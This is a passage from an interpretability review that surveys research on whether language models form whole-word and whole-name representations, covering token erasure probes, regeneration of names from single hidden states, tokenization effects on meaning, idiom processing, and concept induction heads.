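More generally, a linear probe can only find information in a particular format. At each layer, it has one direction in the hidden state for "Star". If the model's vectors for Star Wars and Star Trek shared no component for this token, each vector would still identify its title, and so its first token, but a single direction learned from other text might fail to detect "Star" in either. The probes learned from a random sample of the Pile, in which most positions are not the ends of names. They may have learned how a model usually encodes the previous token, which may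 differ from how it encodes that token at the end of a unit.

New probes trained only on the last tokens of some names and tested on other names would show whether a different linear format exists. Non-linear probes could also detect non-linear formats. *From Tokens to Words* reports that models can regenerate words from their last-token hidden states, which is evidence that the information is not lost altogether.

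Replacement and re-encoding are therefore compatible, because a whole-phrase vector could identify the tokens of a name without listing them, much as a song's title identifies its lyrics. Token erasure is evidence against the idea that the hidden state at "City" keeps "New", "York" and "City" as a list in the format the model uses elsewhere. If it did, the probes should have continued to find them. The hidden state could still contain a list in some other format.

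The drop could instead depend on how often a sequence appeared in the training data. The algorithm recovered sequences such as "began operations" and "its population was", which are common in encyclopaedia articles but have meanings that are predictable from their words. Under usage-based theories, a model could store these as units too, so familiarity and unit formation can't always be separated. Comparing idioms with equally frequent sequences such as "of the" would help show whether frequency explains the drop. If both showed the same drop, erasure would be poor evidence that a sequence is a unit with a single meaning.

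### Unfamiliar names and other models

Unfamiliar names could also help test these explanations. If information about the tokens of an invented town's name fades as fast as it does for "Star Wars", the model can't be replacing them with a stored entry for the town. It might instead be doing something more general at the end of anything that looks like a name. If only known names show the effect, the cause could still be a stored unit or a response to familiarity. Feucht and colleagues tested only known names, and they mention fictional towns and people who aren't famous as open cases.

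Later work shows that models distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names internally, though it measured familiarity, not erasure. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, trained probes that separated real from fabricated entities in every model family tested, including Gemma-4 and Qwen3. The probe scores also correlated with an entity's popularity in two families adapted to Polish, but hardly at all in Gemma-4 and Qwen3. Adding a familiarity direction to the hidden states of Gemma-4-12B at a single layer could lower its refusal rate for unknown entities from 73 per cent to zero. A model can thus use a familiarity signal, which could in principle affect how long the separate tokens stay readable.

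A test of erasure on invented names would have to control for length. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) compares famous, obscure and invented names in a family of Polish models. The researchers tried to match the invented names to the famous ones in length, but under one tokenizer famous athletes' names still averaged 3.19 tokens and invented ones 3.90. Token count alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.681. Because the maximum erasure score rises with length, such a difference could inflate the scores of invented names.

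Feucht and colleagues measured erasure in only two models, both Llamas of similar size. Their code can also train probes on Pythia-6.9b, but they report no results for it. Studies of other model families have tested whether models form whole words. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* finds whole words in the hidden states of every model it tests, whether the words are split randomly or into single characters, but this doesn't show that the pieces have faded.

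Busigin and Pinter offer a possible way to connect the two. They averaged the early-layer hidden states at the last token for the best-recovered fifth of their split words and for the worst-recovered fifth, then took the difference between the two averages. This single direction also separated successes from failures among words left out of the calculation, both in isolation and in context. With shuffled labels, the method performed at chance. Measuring erasure on the same words would show whether it occurs mainly where the model succeeds in combining the tokens, as the replacement account predicts.

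## How much of a phrase one vector can regenerate

Researchers can test whether a model can regenerate a multi-token word or name from one hidden state. They take the hidden state at the last token, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", put it into a prompt that contains nothing else from the original text, and check whether the model writes out all the tokens. If the model had lost "Star" and "Wars" by the time it finished reading the name, it could not write the name out from that hidden state alone.

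### Repeating a word from one hidden state

*From Tokens to Words* uses Patchscopes, a method Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024 for getting a model to put a hidden state's content into words. The prompt was "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", with a hidden state in place of X. For "unhappiness", which is split into "un", "h" and "appiness", this is the hidden state at "appiness". The model has to write all three tokens, although the prompt contains none of them.

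Kaplan and colleagues gave Llama-2-7b multi-token words from Wikipedia articles, along with the preceding text. They then took the hidden state from each layer and inserted it at the input, where the model normally receives the vector for a single token, to see whether the model would repeat the word. Success rose steeply around layers 3 and 4, peaked at layers 5 to 7, where the model repeated 64 per cent of the words, and then declined. The model repeated 77.4 per cent of the words from at least one layer.

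The 64 per cent figure is the better guide, because counting every layer gives each word about thirty attempts. It is still a high rate for vectors that the model never received as input during training. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the words the model never repeated may be missing from its inner lexicon. The method could also explain these failures, since a hidden state from a middle layer differs slightly in format from an input vector.

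*Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) uses the same method to choose words to add to a model's vocabulary, but it counts a word if the model can produce it from the hidden state at any of its tokens, not only the last. A success at the "h" of "unhappiness" would mean that the model had predicted the rest of the word.

Guessing can also help the model produce the last token. Once it has written "un" and "h", it can predict "appiness" from them, so the inserted vector may only have to supply the start of the word. A correct repetition therefore doesn't show that the vector specifies every token.

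Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether these vectors could replace words in running text. They used linear maps fitted to the existing vocabulary to turn the vectors of successfully repeated words into new vocabulary entries, and trained a small correction while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. On Wikipedia text, Llama-2-7b predicted 51.9 per cent of next tokens correctly with the new entries and 52.2 per cent with its original vocabulary. When the researchers built each entry by averaging the vectors of the word's tokens, accuracy fell to 47.3 per cent, even with the same training. The model could evidently use the whole-word vectors for more than repeating the word.

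### Why erasure and regeneration can both occur

These results seem to conflict with the token erasure that Feucht and colleagues found in the same model, because a word is easiest to repeat at about the depth where its tokens have become hard to decode.

The difference lies in how the two tests decode the vector. A linear probe applies a single matrix to it, while the Patchscopes test passes it through all 32 layers of the model. Once the vector has identified the title, those layers can supply the tokens of "Star Wars" from what the model learned in training.

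Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, give a more general reason to doubt that erasure destroys information. They prove that these models map different input texts to different hidden states, and they found no exceptions in billions of comparisons across six models. Their algorithm reconstructs the exact input from hidden states. The proof doesn't show that a model can use all this information, because the difference between two hidden states may be tiny. The regeneration test is more informative about this, since the model itself has to recover the word.

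The regeneration results are consistent with the vector storing a list of recent tokens in a format that linear probes miss. But if it did, a model should be able to regenerate any short sequence of tokens from it, whether or not the sequence forms a unit.

### Names and random sequences

Morand and colleagues tested this with the names of people, places and organisations annotated in CoNLL-2003, a collection of news text. They used Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters and Microsoft's Phi-1.5, Phi-2 and Phi-3.

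Instead of a written instruction, they used a task vector, a learned input vector that prompts the model to write out the name. They trained one for each layer and left the model itself unchanged. If $z^l$ is the hidden state at the last token of a name after layer $l$, and the name consists of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, training looks for the task vector $\theta_l$ that maximises

$$\sum_{\text{names}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P\big(t_i \mid z^l, \theta_l, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}\big).$$

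The same $\theta_l$ is used for every name, so it can't contain the answer, although it could make the model more likely to produce the kinds of names that appear in news stories. As in the Patchscopes test, the model can use the tokens it has already written.

The best models (Pythia-6.9B, Phi-2 and Phi-3) reproduced up to 65 per cent of the names exactly when given only the hidden state and the task vector. Middle layers gave the best results. About 13 per cent of the names are single tokens in Pythia's vocabulary, which makes them easier to reproduce. If Pythia-6.9B got 65 per cent of all the names right, including every single-token name, it would still have reproduced about 60 per cent of the multi-token names.

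For the control, Morand and colleagues replaced the names with random three-token sequences from the same texts, each ending at the end of a word, and trained new task vectors for them. Phi-2 regenerated at most 9 per cent of these sequences. This is strong evidence against the idea that the hidden state keeps a general list of recent tokens, because with such a list the model could regenerate random sequences just as well as names.

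The control is less decisive about whether the names are units. The names have a median length of three tokens, but the 65 per cent includes shorter ones. The later tokens of a name are often easy to predict from the earlier ones, which is less true of random text. Comparing the names with equally frequent phrases that aren't names would show how much of the difference comes from familiarity.

### When the original text is available

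Morand and colleagues repeated the experiment with the source text in the prompt, so that the model could copy the name. Phi-2 reproduced 93 per cent of names from hidden states at layer 20, compared with 64 per cent without the text. It reproduced only 19 per cent of random three-token sequences.

That last figure is surprisingly low, since the whole sequence is in the model's context. To copy a name, the model has to find where it begins. Nothing in the text marks the start of a random sequence, so the model has to count back three tokens. Morand and colleagues conclude that models have specialised mechanisms for handling names and perhaps other meaningful units. The result is good evidence that a model can identify where a name starts and ends, but weaker evidence about what the vector stores, because the model could be copying the spelling from the text.

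The researchers conclude from the difference between 93 and 64 per cent that models do not generally store a whole name in the hidden state at its last token. When the text is available, a model can attend to it, so a second copy would be of little use. This is plausible, but a failure to regenerate a name doesn't prove that the information is missing, because a single task vector per layer may not be the best way to extract it. The result may also depend on the prompt, since one task vector trained with the source text still produced 41 per cent of the names when the researchers removed that text.

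How often a name appears in training data matters more than how many tokens it has. Morand and colleagues found this by grouping the names by length and by frequency in the Pile, the Pythia models' training data, though longer names also tend to be rarer. For frequent names, the hidden state at the last token was often enough to regenerate the name, as if it had its own vocabulary entry, while regenerating rare names often required the text as well.

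We would expect this if training gives frequent names their own stored representations. A model might form a more complete vector when it reads a common name, but it might also need less from the vector because it can finish a common name from its first token. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could insert the hidden state, supply the first token of a different name, and see which name the model continues.

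### Adding the tokens together

A name may also be easier to regenerate from the average of the hidden states at all its tokens than from the hidden state at the last token. Morand and colleagues tested this with Phi-2. Before the first layer, each hidden state is just the vector for one token, so the average contains every token of the name but not their order. From this average, the model reproduced 51 per cent of the names, compared with 33 per cent from the last token's vector alone.

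Because the order information was missing, the model sometimes scrambled the letters, writing "ITALY" as "YALIT". In most of the successful cases, it must have inferred the order from what it had already learned about names.

The 33 per cent figure is also a useful baseline. Before the first layer, the vector for a name's last token contains nothing about the tokens before it. The model could still get a third of the names right because some have only one token and others have endings distinctive enough to guess the rest. The last token's hidden state at the middle layers gave up to 64 per cent, so the processing in between accounts for roughly 31 percentage points of that.

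The 64 per cent is also higher than the 51 per cent from the average of the input vectors, so the middle-layer state must hold more than an unordered mixture of tokens. The extra information could be the order of the tokens, the identity of the person or place, or both.

Averaging improved regeneration at later layers too, as did a trained linear transformation that strengthened or removed parts of the vector. But both changes made facts about landmarks harder to extract. Morand and colleagues used 50 examples to train another linear map, which turned the vector for a landmark into the vector for its country. With the original last-token states, the model then wrote the correct country for 74 per cent of the test landmarks, and it did worse with averaged or transformed states.

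### How much a vector could hold

Morand and colleagues also started from random noise and adjusted a vector until the model, given the usual task vector, generated a chosen name. This worked for almost any name of reasonable length, so a lack of room in the vector can't explain why models fail to regenerate rare names. The model could generate the name from a suitable vector, but it didn't produce such a vector when it processed the name in a text.

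Other researchers have pushed this much further. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, calculated an upper limit from the number of bits in a vector. If a vector has $d$ numbers of $b$ bits each and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, the number of tokens it can specify is at most

$$L \leq \frac{d \times b}{\log_2 |V|}.$$

A vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers can encode at most about 1,931 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256, assuming that any token can follow any other. Ordinary text is more predictable, so the model can fill in part of it without information from the vector.

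They then optimised a separate input vector for each text, keeping the model fixed. Llama-3.1-8B could predict passages of up to 1,568 tokens from one such vector with at least 99 per cent accuracy, but the maximum for random words was 792 tokens. The vector reduced the model's uncertainty by about as much in both cases, 4,866 bits for passages from books and 4,541 for random words. The limit depends on how much information the text contains rather than its length.

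In these tests, the model received the correct preceding tokens at every step, even after a mistake. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) let it continue from its own output instead. Average accuracy on 1,568-token passages fell from 99.96 to 40.44 per cent, because an error at the beginning could make everything after it wrong. They then lengthened the target one token at a time, stopping when the model could no longer reproduce all of it perfectly. The average was still 1,438 tokens, so one vector can regenerate a long passage, though a somewhat shorter one than first reported.

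They also cut Llama-3.1-8B down to its first few layers and briefly retrained it. The shortened model could recover 97 tokens from a single vector when it had one layer and 400 when it had four. Much of the unpacking evidently depends on depth, which helps explain why a probe that applies a single matrix recovers so little.

In all these experiments the model writes one token at a time and can use its own output. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, removed that help. They fed the model a vector $e$ followed by repeated copies of a second vector $m$:

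$$[e, m, m, \dots, m].$$

The model had to predict the first token of the text at $e$, the second at the first copy of $m$, and so on, in a single pass, without receiving any of its predictions as input. Llama-3.1-8B produced up to 724 tokens of natural text and 512 tokens of random words with at least 99 per cent accuracy. When all texts shared the same $m$, so that only $e$ was specific to a text, it produced 362 tokens of natural text.

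With two vectors, a smaller Llama model reconstructed 256 tokens almost perfectly, but when the researchers used copies of one vector throughout, it got only 45 per cent of tokens right in two-token texts. They suggest that one vector may carry the text while the other has a structural role, but they could not establish how these roles are divided, because either vector could be shared between texts.

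A model can therefore produce many tokens from a vector without recomputing the later ones from the earlier ones. But an optimiser searched for these vectors over thousands of steps, and nothing suggests that a model forms similar ones when it reads or writes text in ordinary use.

The model also cannot use such vectors for other purposes, though one would expect a whole-phrase vector to allow this. Tarasov and colleagues placed an optimised vector in front of the passage it encoded and asked Llama-3.1-8B to choose the passage's correct ending. Accuracy fell from 61.9 to 40.8 per cent, even though the passage was still there. On a test that required written answers, accuracy dropped almost to zero, while a random vector in the same place had little effect. They describe this kind of reconstruction as brittle steering, meaning that the vector makes the model produce the right tokens without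 giving it a usable representation of the passage.

Kaplan and colleagues instead took vectors from a model as it processed text, and the model could use these vectors in running text with almost no loss of accuracy. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different and these vectors received a trained correction. Still, it suggests that a vector can represent a unit without regenerating it perfectly. Perfect regeneration also seems insufficient, because a vector can regenerate 792 tokens of random words, which do not form a unit.

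### The thing or the string

A vector from which a model writes "Rangoon" could represent the city or just the word. Some of the failures that Morand and colleagues list help distinguish the two. From the hidden state for "Rangoon", Phi-2 wrote "Yangon", another name for the same city, and from the one for "Major" it wrote "John Major". Both count as errors because the test requires an exact match, but the model seems to have kept track of what the name referred to.

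In other failures, the output no longer names the same place or person. "IGLS", a place name, became "GLIS", which has the same letters in a different order. "Ole Einar Bjorndalen" became "Bjorn Dæhlie", a different Norwegian skier, so the vector seems to have retained the nationality and the sport but not the individual.

*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) systematically studied whether models represent things or the strings that name them. If a model represents things, "Georgia" the country and "Georgia" the US state should have different vectors, and two names for one rugby team should have similar ones. If it represents strings, the reverse should hold.

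The researchers took hidden states from GPT-2, two sizes of Llama-2, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B at the last tokens of names in about 160,000 sentences. Each model read the sentence twice, and the researchers used the name's second appearance so that the hidden state could also reflect the words after the name. They reduced each state to 20 numbers and scored whether mentions of the same thing formed a separate cluster, with 1 meaning perfect separation.

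The models' overall scores were between 0.8 and 0.9 for names with several possible meanings and between 0.66 and 0.8 for things with several names, well above the baselines, which included word vectors that ignore context. In Llama-2-7b, the score for names with several meanings rose from 0.38 before the first layer to 0.87 at layer 8, and the score for things with several names rose from 0.3 to 0.81. Layer 8 is close to the depth at which Kaplan and colleagues could best regenerate words from the same model.

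The clusters don't prove that each hidden state mainly represents a particular entity. The method that reduces each hidden state to 20 numbers uses the correct labels to find directions that separate the entities, so it can bring out information that makes up only a small part of the hidden state. Context may also help separate the clusters, since sentences about the country of Georgia differ in topic from sentences about the U.S. state, and the hidden states could reflect the topic as well as the place.

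Scores still dropped when the names of one thing were spelled very differently, as with the basketball team Saski Baskonia, which also appears as "Taugrés". Llama-2-7b scored only about 0.5 in such cases. Its answers were also less consistent when the researchers gave it prompts such as "[X] was founded in" with very different names for the same organisation. The most common answer made up 39 per cent of the answers on average for 20 such organisations, compared with 71 per cent for 20 whose names looked similar. Sakata and colleagues attribute this to poorly separated representations, but a very different name may also be rarer, and the model may know less about the organisation under that name.

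They also inserted hidden states into a new prompt, as in the regeneration tests, but asked the model to choose between two names instead of spelling one out. For example, given the hidden state for San Diego or San Francisco, Llama-2-13B had to decide which city it referred to. Across about 7,800 entities, the model chose correctly in roughly 74 per cent of cases when the states came from early layers, compared with 50 per cent by chance. It did slightly better on entities with better-separated clusters, with a correlation of 0.18.

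The last-token vector thus seems to contain information about both the thing named and the wording of the name, in proportions that vary from name to name. Regenerating a name from its vector is therefore limited evidence of how a model writes names. A model with a vector for the city could still write "New York City", "New York" or "NYC", and which one it writes could depend on the surrounding text as much as on the vector.

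## Evidence that the separate tokens still matter

In *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, Haslett (2025) tested whether GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B treat two words as more alike when they share a token. Shared tokens affected the answers of all three models. If a model turned every word into a vector that reflected only its meaning, the way the tokenizer split the word would not matter.

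### Shared tokens and judgements of meaning

Most of Haslett's experiments use Chinese characters. Many characters contain a semantic radical, a component that hints at the meaning. The characters for "tea" and "stem", for example, both contain the "grass" radical. Computers typically store a character as three bytes, and characters with the same radical often begin with the same two bytes. Tokenizers often split a character's bytes across tokens, so the first token is a good but imperfect clue to the radical. Two characters that begin with the same GPT-4 token share a radical about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for random pairs.

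Because the clue is imperfect, Haslett could vary the token and the radical separately. Each test character had four partners: one shared both its radical and its first token, one shared only the radical, one shared only the first token, and one shared neither. There were 1,286 such sets for GPT-4, 204 for Llama 3 and 130 for GPT-4o. Haslett had the models judge whether two characters contained the same radical, rate how similar they were in meaning, and pick the odd one out of five. The table gives the effect of a shared first token after adjusting for shared radicals and for similarity in meaning, as measured by FastText, an older method that gives each word a vector based on the contexts in which it appears.

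| Effect of sharing a first token on | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of answering that the radicals match | +0.22 | +0.54 | +0.43 |
| Similarity rating, from 1 to 5 | +0.59 | +0.26 | +0.74 |
| Probability of being picked as the odd one out | −0.29 | −0.46 | −0.43 |

GPT-4o and Llama 3 were more likely to label two characters' radicals as matching when the characters shared only a token than when they shared only a radical. The similarity ratings are the most relevant result because the prompt for them was about meaning and didn't mention radicals.

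A further experiment used words from 12 European languages. The models again had to pick the odd one out of five, and four of the words always ended in the same suffix, which was also their last token. In one English example, these four were "fermenting", "professing", "captioning" and "enveloping", and the fifth was "whimpering", which has the same suffix but ends in the GPT-4 token "pering". GPT-4 and GPT-4o picked such words 34 per cent of the time and Llama 3 26 per cent, compared with 20 per cent by chance. When the fifth word had a different suffix, GPT-4 and GPT-4o picked it more than 90 per cent of the time and Llama 3 about 60 per cent. How a word was split therefore affected the models' choices, but much less than its suffix did. The effect of the split was significant in English for all three models, though not in every language.

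Haslett measured only answers and their probabilities, not hidden states. The characters and words were in the prompt, so the models' attention heads could attend to the individual tokens while answering. A model could therefore have a good whole-word vector at the last token and still be influenced by the separate tokens. The odd-one-out question also doesn't specify what makes a word different, so a model that chooses by spelling may still represent the meanings correctly.

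Haslett mentions another possible explanation, that the tokens influenced the whole-word representations only during training. Characters that share a token would then have similar vectors even if the model no longer used the token. The experiments can't distinguish this from continuing use of the tokens. Haslett also presented the words and characters in isolation and expects the effect to be smaller in full sentences.

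The results still suggest that detokenization leaves some trace of how a word was split. Kaplan and colleagues showed that Llama-2-7b can often recover a word from an unusual split, but the pieces can still influence the recovered word.

### How much meaning the tokens carry

A model can work out the meaning of an unfamiliar word from its tokens only if the tokens carry information about that meaning. Haslett and Cai (2025), in *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?*, examined this in 41 languages with the tokenizers of GPT-2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For each language and tokenizer, they took 100,000 pairs of words that shared a token and compared them with random pairs and with pairs that shared a string of the same length as a token. For example, "baton" and "bathe" share the GPT-4 token "bat", while "baton" and "glutton" share only the letters "ton".

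Words that shared a token were more similar in meaning. Averaged over the languages other than English, their FastText similarity was about 52 per cent higher than for random pairs and 12 per cent higher than for pairs with a shared string. FastText builds its vectors partly from pieces of words, which could inflate these figures, but word2vec, which doesn't, gave similar ones (57 and 8 per cent). The tokens were useful even when they didn't look like meaningful parts of words. For example, GPT-4 splits "encodings" into "enc" and "odings", and "enc" also begins "encoders" and "encodified".

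This study shows that the tokens contain information a model could use, but it does not measure hidden states. Its only evidence about a model's behaviour is a comparison with GPT-4's scores on a test of general knowledge in 27 languages. The scores depended more on how informative the tokens were in languages with little text on the web, as one would expect if GPT-4 composes the meanings of words it has had less chance to memorise. Haslett and Cai call this evidence only suggestive, because languages with informative tokens also tend to be written more like English.

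A model cannot have a stored entry for a word it has never seen, such as "encodification" the first time someone uses it, so the model has to work out the word's meaning from the tokens and the context.

### Words as ordered sequences of vectors

Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, go further and propose that the right mathematical object for a multi-token word is a sequence of vectors, with one vector for each token. They take these vectors from the model's output step. If $u(w_i)$ is the output vector for token $w_i$, a word with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_t$ is the matrix

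$$W = \big(u(w_1),\, u(w_2),\, \dots,\, u(w_t)\big).$$

The hypothesis requires these vectors to be linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Mathematicians call such a sequence a frame. To compare a word $A$ that has $k_1$ tokens with a word $B$ that has $k_2$, the method matches their vectors position by position:

$$\rho(A,B) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k_1 k_2}} \sum_{j=1}^{\min(k_1,k_2)} a_j^\top M\, b_j,$$

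where $M$ is a fixed matrix that rescales the space so that unrelated concepts are at right angles.

This measure depends on token order. Gemma 2 splits "admit" into "ad" and "mit", and the Spanish word "mitad" ("half") into "mit" and "ad". Averaging the token vectors would give both words the same vector. Under this measure, if each token vector has length one and the vectors for different tokens are at right angles, "admit" has a similarity of 1 with itself and 0 with "mitad".

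The same simplified calculation shows how much the measure depends on the way the tokenizer splits words. If "meatless" and "meatball" both begin with the token "meat" and have different second tokens, their similarity is 0.5. If "herbivore" shares no token with "meatless", their similarity is 0, although both words relate to not eating meat. Real token vectors are not exactly at right angles, so related words can score higher than this, but only through similarities between tokens in matching positions.

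A concept is then an average of the frames of words that share a meaning, defined as the frame with the smallest total squared distance to those words. Valois and colleagues took the groups of words from WordNet, a database of synonyms, in several languages. This let them represent concepts such as "vegetarian" that have few or no single-token words.

The evidence for the hypothesis is fairly weak. More than 99 per cent of the words in the database have linearly independent token vectors, but a few vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions will nearly always be independent, whether or not the model treats the word as a sequence. Words also resemble the average for their own concept more than random frames do, but this comparison is partly circular because each word helped to form that average.

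They also used concepts to guide what a model writes. At each step, the method tries the model's $k$ most probable next tokens and keeps the one whose final hidden states best match the chosen concept. With Llama 3.1 70B and a concept formed by subtracting "man" from "woman", larger values of $k$ moved the text further towards the concept. But the researchers measured success with the score the method maximises, and they tested only this concept quantitatively. They did not compare frames with single vectors, so the results don't show that a sequence works better than a single vector. The 2025 journal version adds the Qwen-2-VL models to the three families in the original.

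The hypothesis can hold even if the model also represents a whole phrase as one vector. A word's frame is made of output vectors, which are fixed before the model reads any text, so it describes the vocabulary and not the middle layers. A model could gather "meatless" into one vector around layer 5 and still need a separate output vector for each token when it writes the word. To find out whether frames also describe the middle layers, researchers would have to compare how well the last-token hidden state and the full sequence of hidden states predict what the model does with the word.

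### Idioms

A word's tokens can give some clue to its meaning, but the individual words of "kick the bucket" don't indicate that it means "die". A model that interprets the idiom correctly must have learned something about the combination.

An early study, *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (Haviv, Cohen and colleagues, 2022), looked only at how models complete idioms. It gave models 814 English idioms without the last word, as in "play it by". It left out idioms whose ending a model could guess from part of the prompt, so a correct answer probably came from memory. The large version of GPT-2 completed 48 per cent correctly. The logit lens showed that the correct word first rose to the top of the ranking, with a probability still below 0.1 at around layer 20 of 36, and that its probability then rose to more than 0.6. Disabling feed-forward neurons in early layers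 harmed recall, but disabling them in upper layers did not.

These results show that GPT-2 has memorised what follows "play it by", but they don't show that it represents the idiom as a unit or encodes its meaning, "to improvise".

Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, compared hidden states in Gemma 2-2B at the last token of "That was a piece of cake" and "That was easy". By layer 4 their cosine similarity was about 0.6, while for variants such as "a slice of cake" it stayed below about 0.45. To see which connections between tokens the similarity depended on, Gomes replaced them with those from the variants. Most of the important attention was in layers 0 to 2 and at the idiom's last token, before the figurative meaning appeared in layers 3 to 5. Other researchers found a similar process for words split into several tokens.

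One attention head in layer 2 contributed to six of the eight idioms Gomes tested. It matched particular words, such as "music" with "faced", rather than responding to a general sign of an idiom. The match was not always exact, since the head's score for "kicked" was 72 from "bucket" and still averaged 66 from "buckets" and "pail", which don't complete the idiom. Gomes acknowledges that eight idioms in one small model are a narrow basis for general conclusions. The search also left out the processing within each position, where the figurative meaning presumably forms.

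*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang et al., 2025) provides stronger evidence from 245 idioms that also make sense literally. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so", which could continue with "old" or "sick" if he dies and with "angry" or "mad" if he kicks a container. When they replaced the output of layer 1 attention at the idiom's tokens with an average, the total probability of the figurative continuations fell by 0.30 and that of the literal ones rose by 0.16. Ablating early feed-forward layers had a similar effect. From layer 4 onwards, ablations at these positions made little difference.

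They also found that the models keep the literal meaning. At the next word, "because", the middle layers favoured the figurative meaning. Later positions can also attend directly to the idiom's tokens. To isolate that route, the researchers replaced the hidden states at the idiom with those from a figurative paraphrase and restored the original state at "because". The probability of the literal continuations fell by up to 0.25. With a literal paraphrase, the probability of the figurative continuations fell by at most 0.10. The direct route therefore carries mainly the literal meaning. Three other Llama and Qwen models showed the same division.

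Oh and colleagues suggest that early layers combine the idiom "kick the bucket" into a unified figurative representation, and that later processing can "retokenize" this into a literal one. Retokenizing may not be necessary, because the hidden states at "kick" and "bucket" remain available and could supply the literal meaning. They also changed all the idiom's token positions together in their experiments, so the results don't show that the figurative meaning is in a single vector at "bucket".

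Models may not rely only on memory to understand idioms. *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025) estimates which idioms in six languages models have memorised, and finds that models are more accurate on those. But in Chinese, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-v3 also did well on idioms they had not memorised. The study suggests that they may have used the meanings of the parts or the context, but it measures only their answers, so it can't show which.

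### Why the evidence is weaker for phrases

Researchers have tested whether words and names can be regenerated from a single hidden state, but neither Gomes nor Oh and colleagues tested this for idioms. Their results do give some support to the gathering claim, since the meaning of the combination appears early and partly at the last token.

The last word of an idiom can also have a meaning of its own, unlike "appiness", the last token of "unhappiness". After "kick the bucket", the model may need the literal meaning of "bucket" if the next sentence is about a spilt pail. The hidden state at "bucket" would have to represent both the idiom and the object, unless other positions represented one of them. Researchers could put this state into the repetition prompt and see whether the model writes "kick the bucket", "die" or just "bucket".

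The evidence is weaker still for familiar phrases with a predictable meaning. The neurons that respond to "social security" and the token erasure at the end of "began operations" show that models register familiar combinations, but not that a model has one vector from which it could understand or write the phrase. These phrases are also harder to test than idioms, because a model can get their meaning right by combining the words.

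### What a mixed account would predict

The evidence on both sides is consistent with models representing frequent units as wholes and composing rare ones from their parts. The effect of frequency would probably be gradual, and a model could use both methods for the same word. This would explain why frequent names are easier to regenerate from one vector. If so, the words that Llama-2-7b never managed to repeat should mostly be rare.

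The account also predicts that shared tokens affect judgements of rare words more than common ones. Haslett's results only partly support this. The characters tested with GPT-4o and Llama 3 were rarer than those tested with GPT-4, and the token effect was larger in two of the three Chinese tasks. In the similarity ratings, however, GPT-4o showed the smallest effect of the three models. Comparing different models is a poor test, since they differ in much more than the frequency of the characters they were tested on. A better test would compare rare and common words within the same model.

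Interventions could test the account more directly. If researchers blocked later positions from attending to any token of a word except its last, the model should still understand common words but have more trouble with rare ones. For idioms, the figurative meaning should survive better than the literal one, provided the model has gathered the figurative meaning at the last token. The account would be less plausible if the block affected common and rare words equally, or if token effects were just as strong for words that the model can regenerate perfectly from one vector.

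## Attention heads that copy whole words and names

A model that has read "windowpane" may need to write it again later in the text. It could look up and copy the tokens "window", "p" and "ane" one at a time, or it could retrieve the hidden state at "ane", which represents the whole word, and write all three tokens from that. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found attention heads suited to each method in four open models.

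### Copying one token at a time

An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the simplest mechanism, which needs two attention layers. In the earlier layer, a head at B attends to the previous position and adds information about A to B's hidden state. In the later layer, a head at the new A uses this information to attend to B and copies B.

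Llama-2-7b splits "waxwing", the name of a bird, into "w", "ax" and "wing". When the model is copying the word from earlier in the text and has just written "w", an induction head can find the "ax" that followed the earlier "w". Once the model has written "ax", the head can find "wing" the same way. Each search starts from the token just written, so the model can copy the word without a vector for the bird.

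This method doesn't work for translation. In an example from Feucht and colleagues, the French word for "potatoes" takes four tokens and the English word takes two, "pot" and "atoes", so there is no sequence to copy. They therefore looked for heads that copy the whole word, which they call concept induction heads. They call the ordinary kind token induction heads.

Both names describe a head's behaviour, not its mechanism. The essay *some common confusion about induction heads* warns that researchers often identify induction heads in large models by their behaviour and then assume that they work by the simple mechanism, an explanation that is incomplete even for a model with two attention layers.

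### A test on the second token

To find concept induction heads, Feucht and colleagues tested whether a head's output affects the token after next. For "waxwing", the clean prompt starts with random tokens ending in "bar", followed by "waxwing". After a line break, the same random tokens appear again, followed only by "w". The corrupted prompt has other random tokens in place of everything before the line break, so the model has no "waxwing" to copy.

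They took one head's output at the second "bar" in the clean run and inserted it at the same position in the corrupted run. They then measured the effect one position later, at "w", where the model should predict "ax". If $c_2$ is the second token of a unit $c$, the concept copying score of head $h$ is the average change in that token's probability over a set $C$ of units:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \Big[ P_{\text{patched}}(c_2) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(c_2) \Big].$$

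The researchers used 1,024 names from CounterFact as the units. For the corresponding token copying score, they used random sequences and measured the probability of the first token.

The concept copying score helps test whether a model carries information about later tokens forward. The text, including the "w", is the same with and without the patch, and nothing in it refers to a waxwing. If the patch makes "ax" more likely, the information must come from the head's output at "bar", before the unit begins, and reach "w" through attention in later layers. A model that predicted "ax" only from the text would show no increase.

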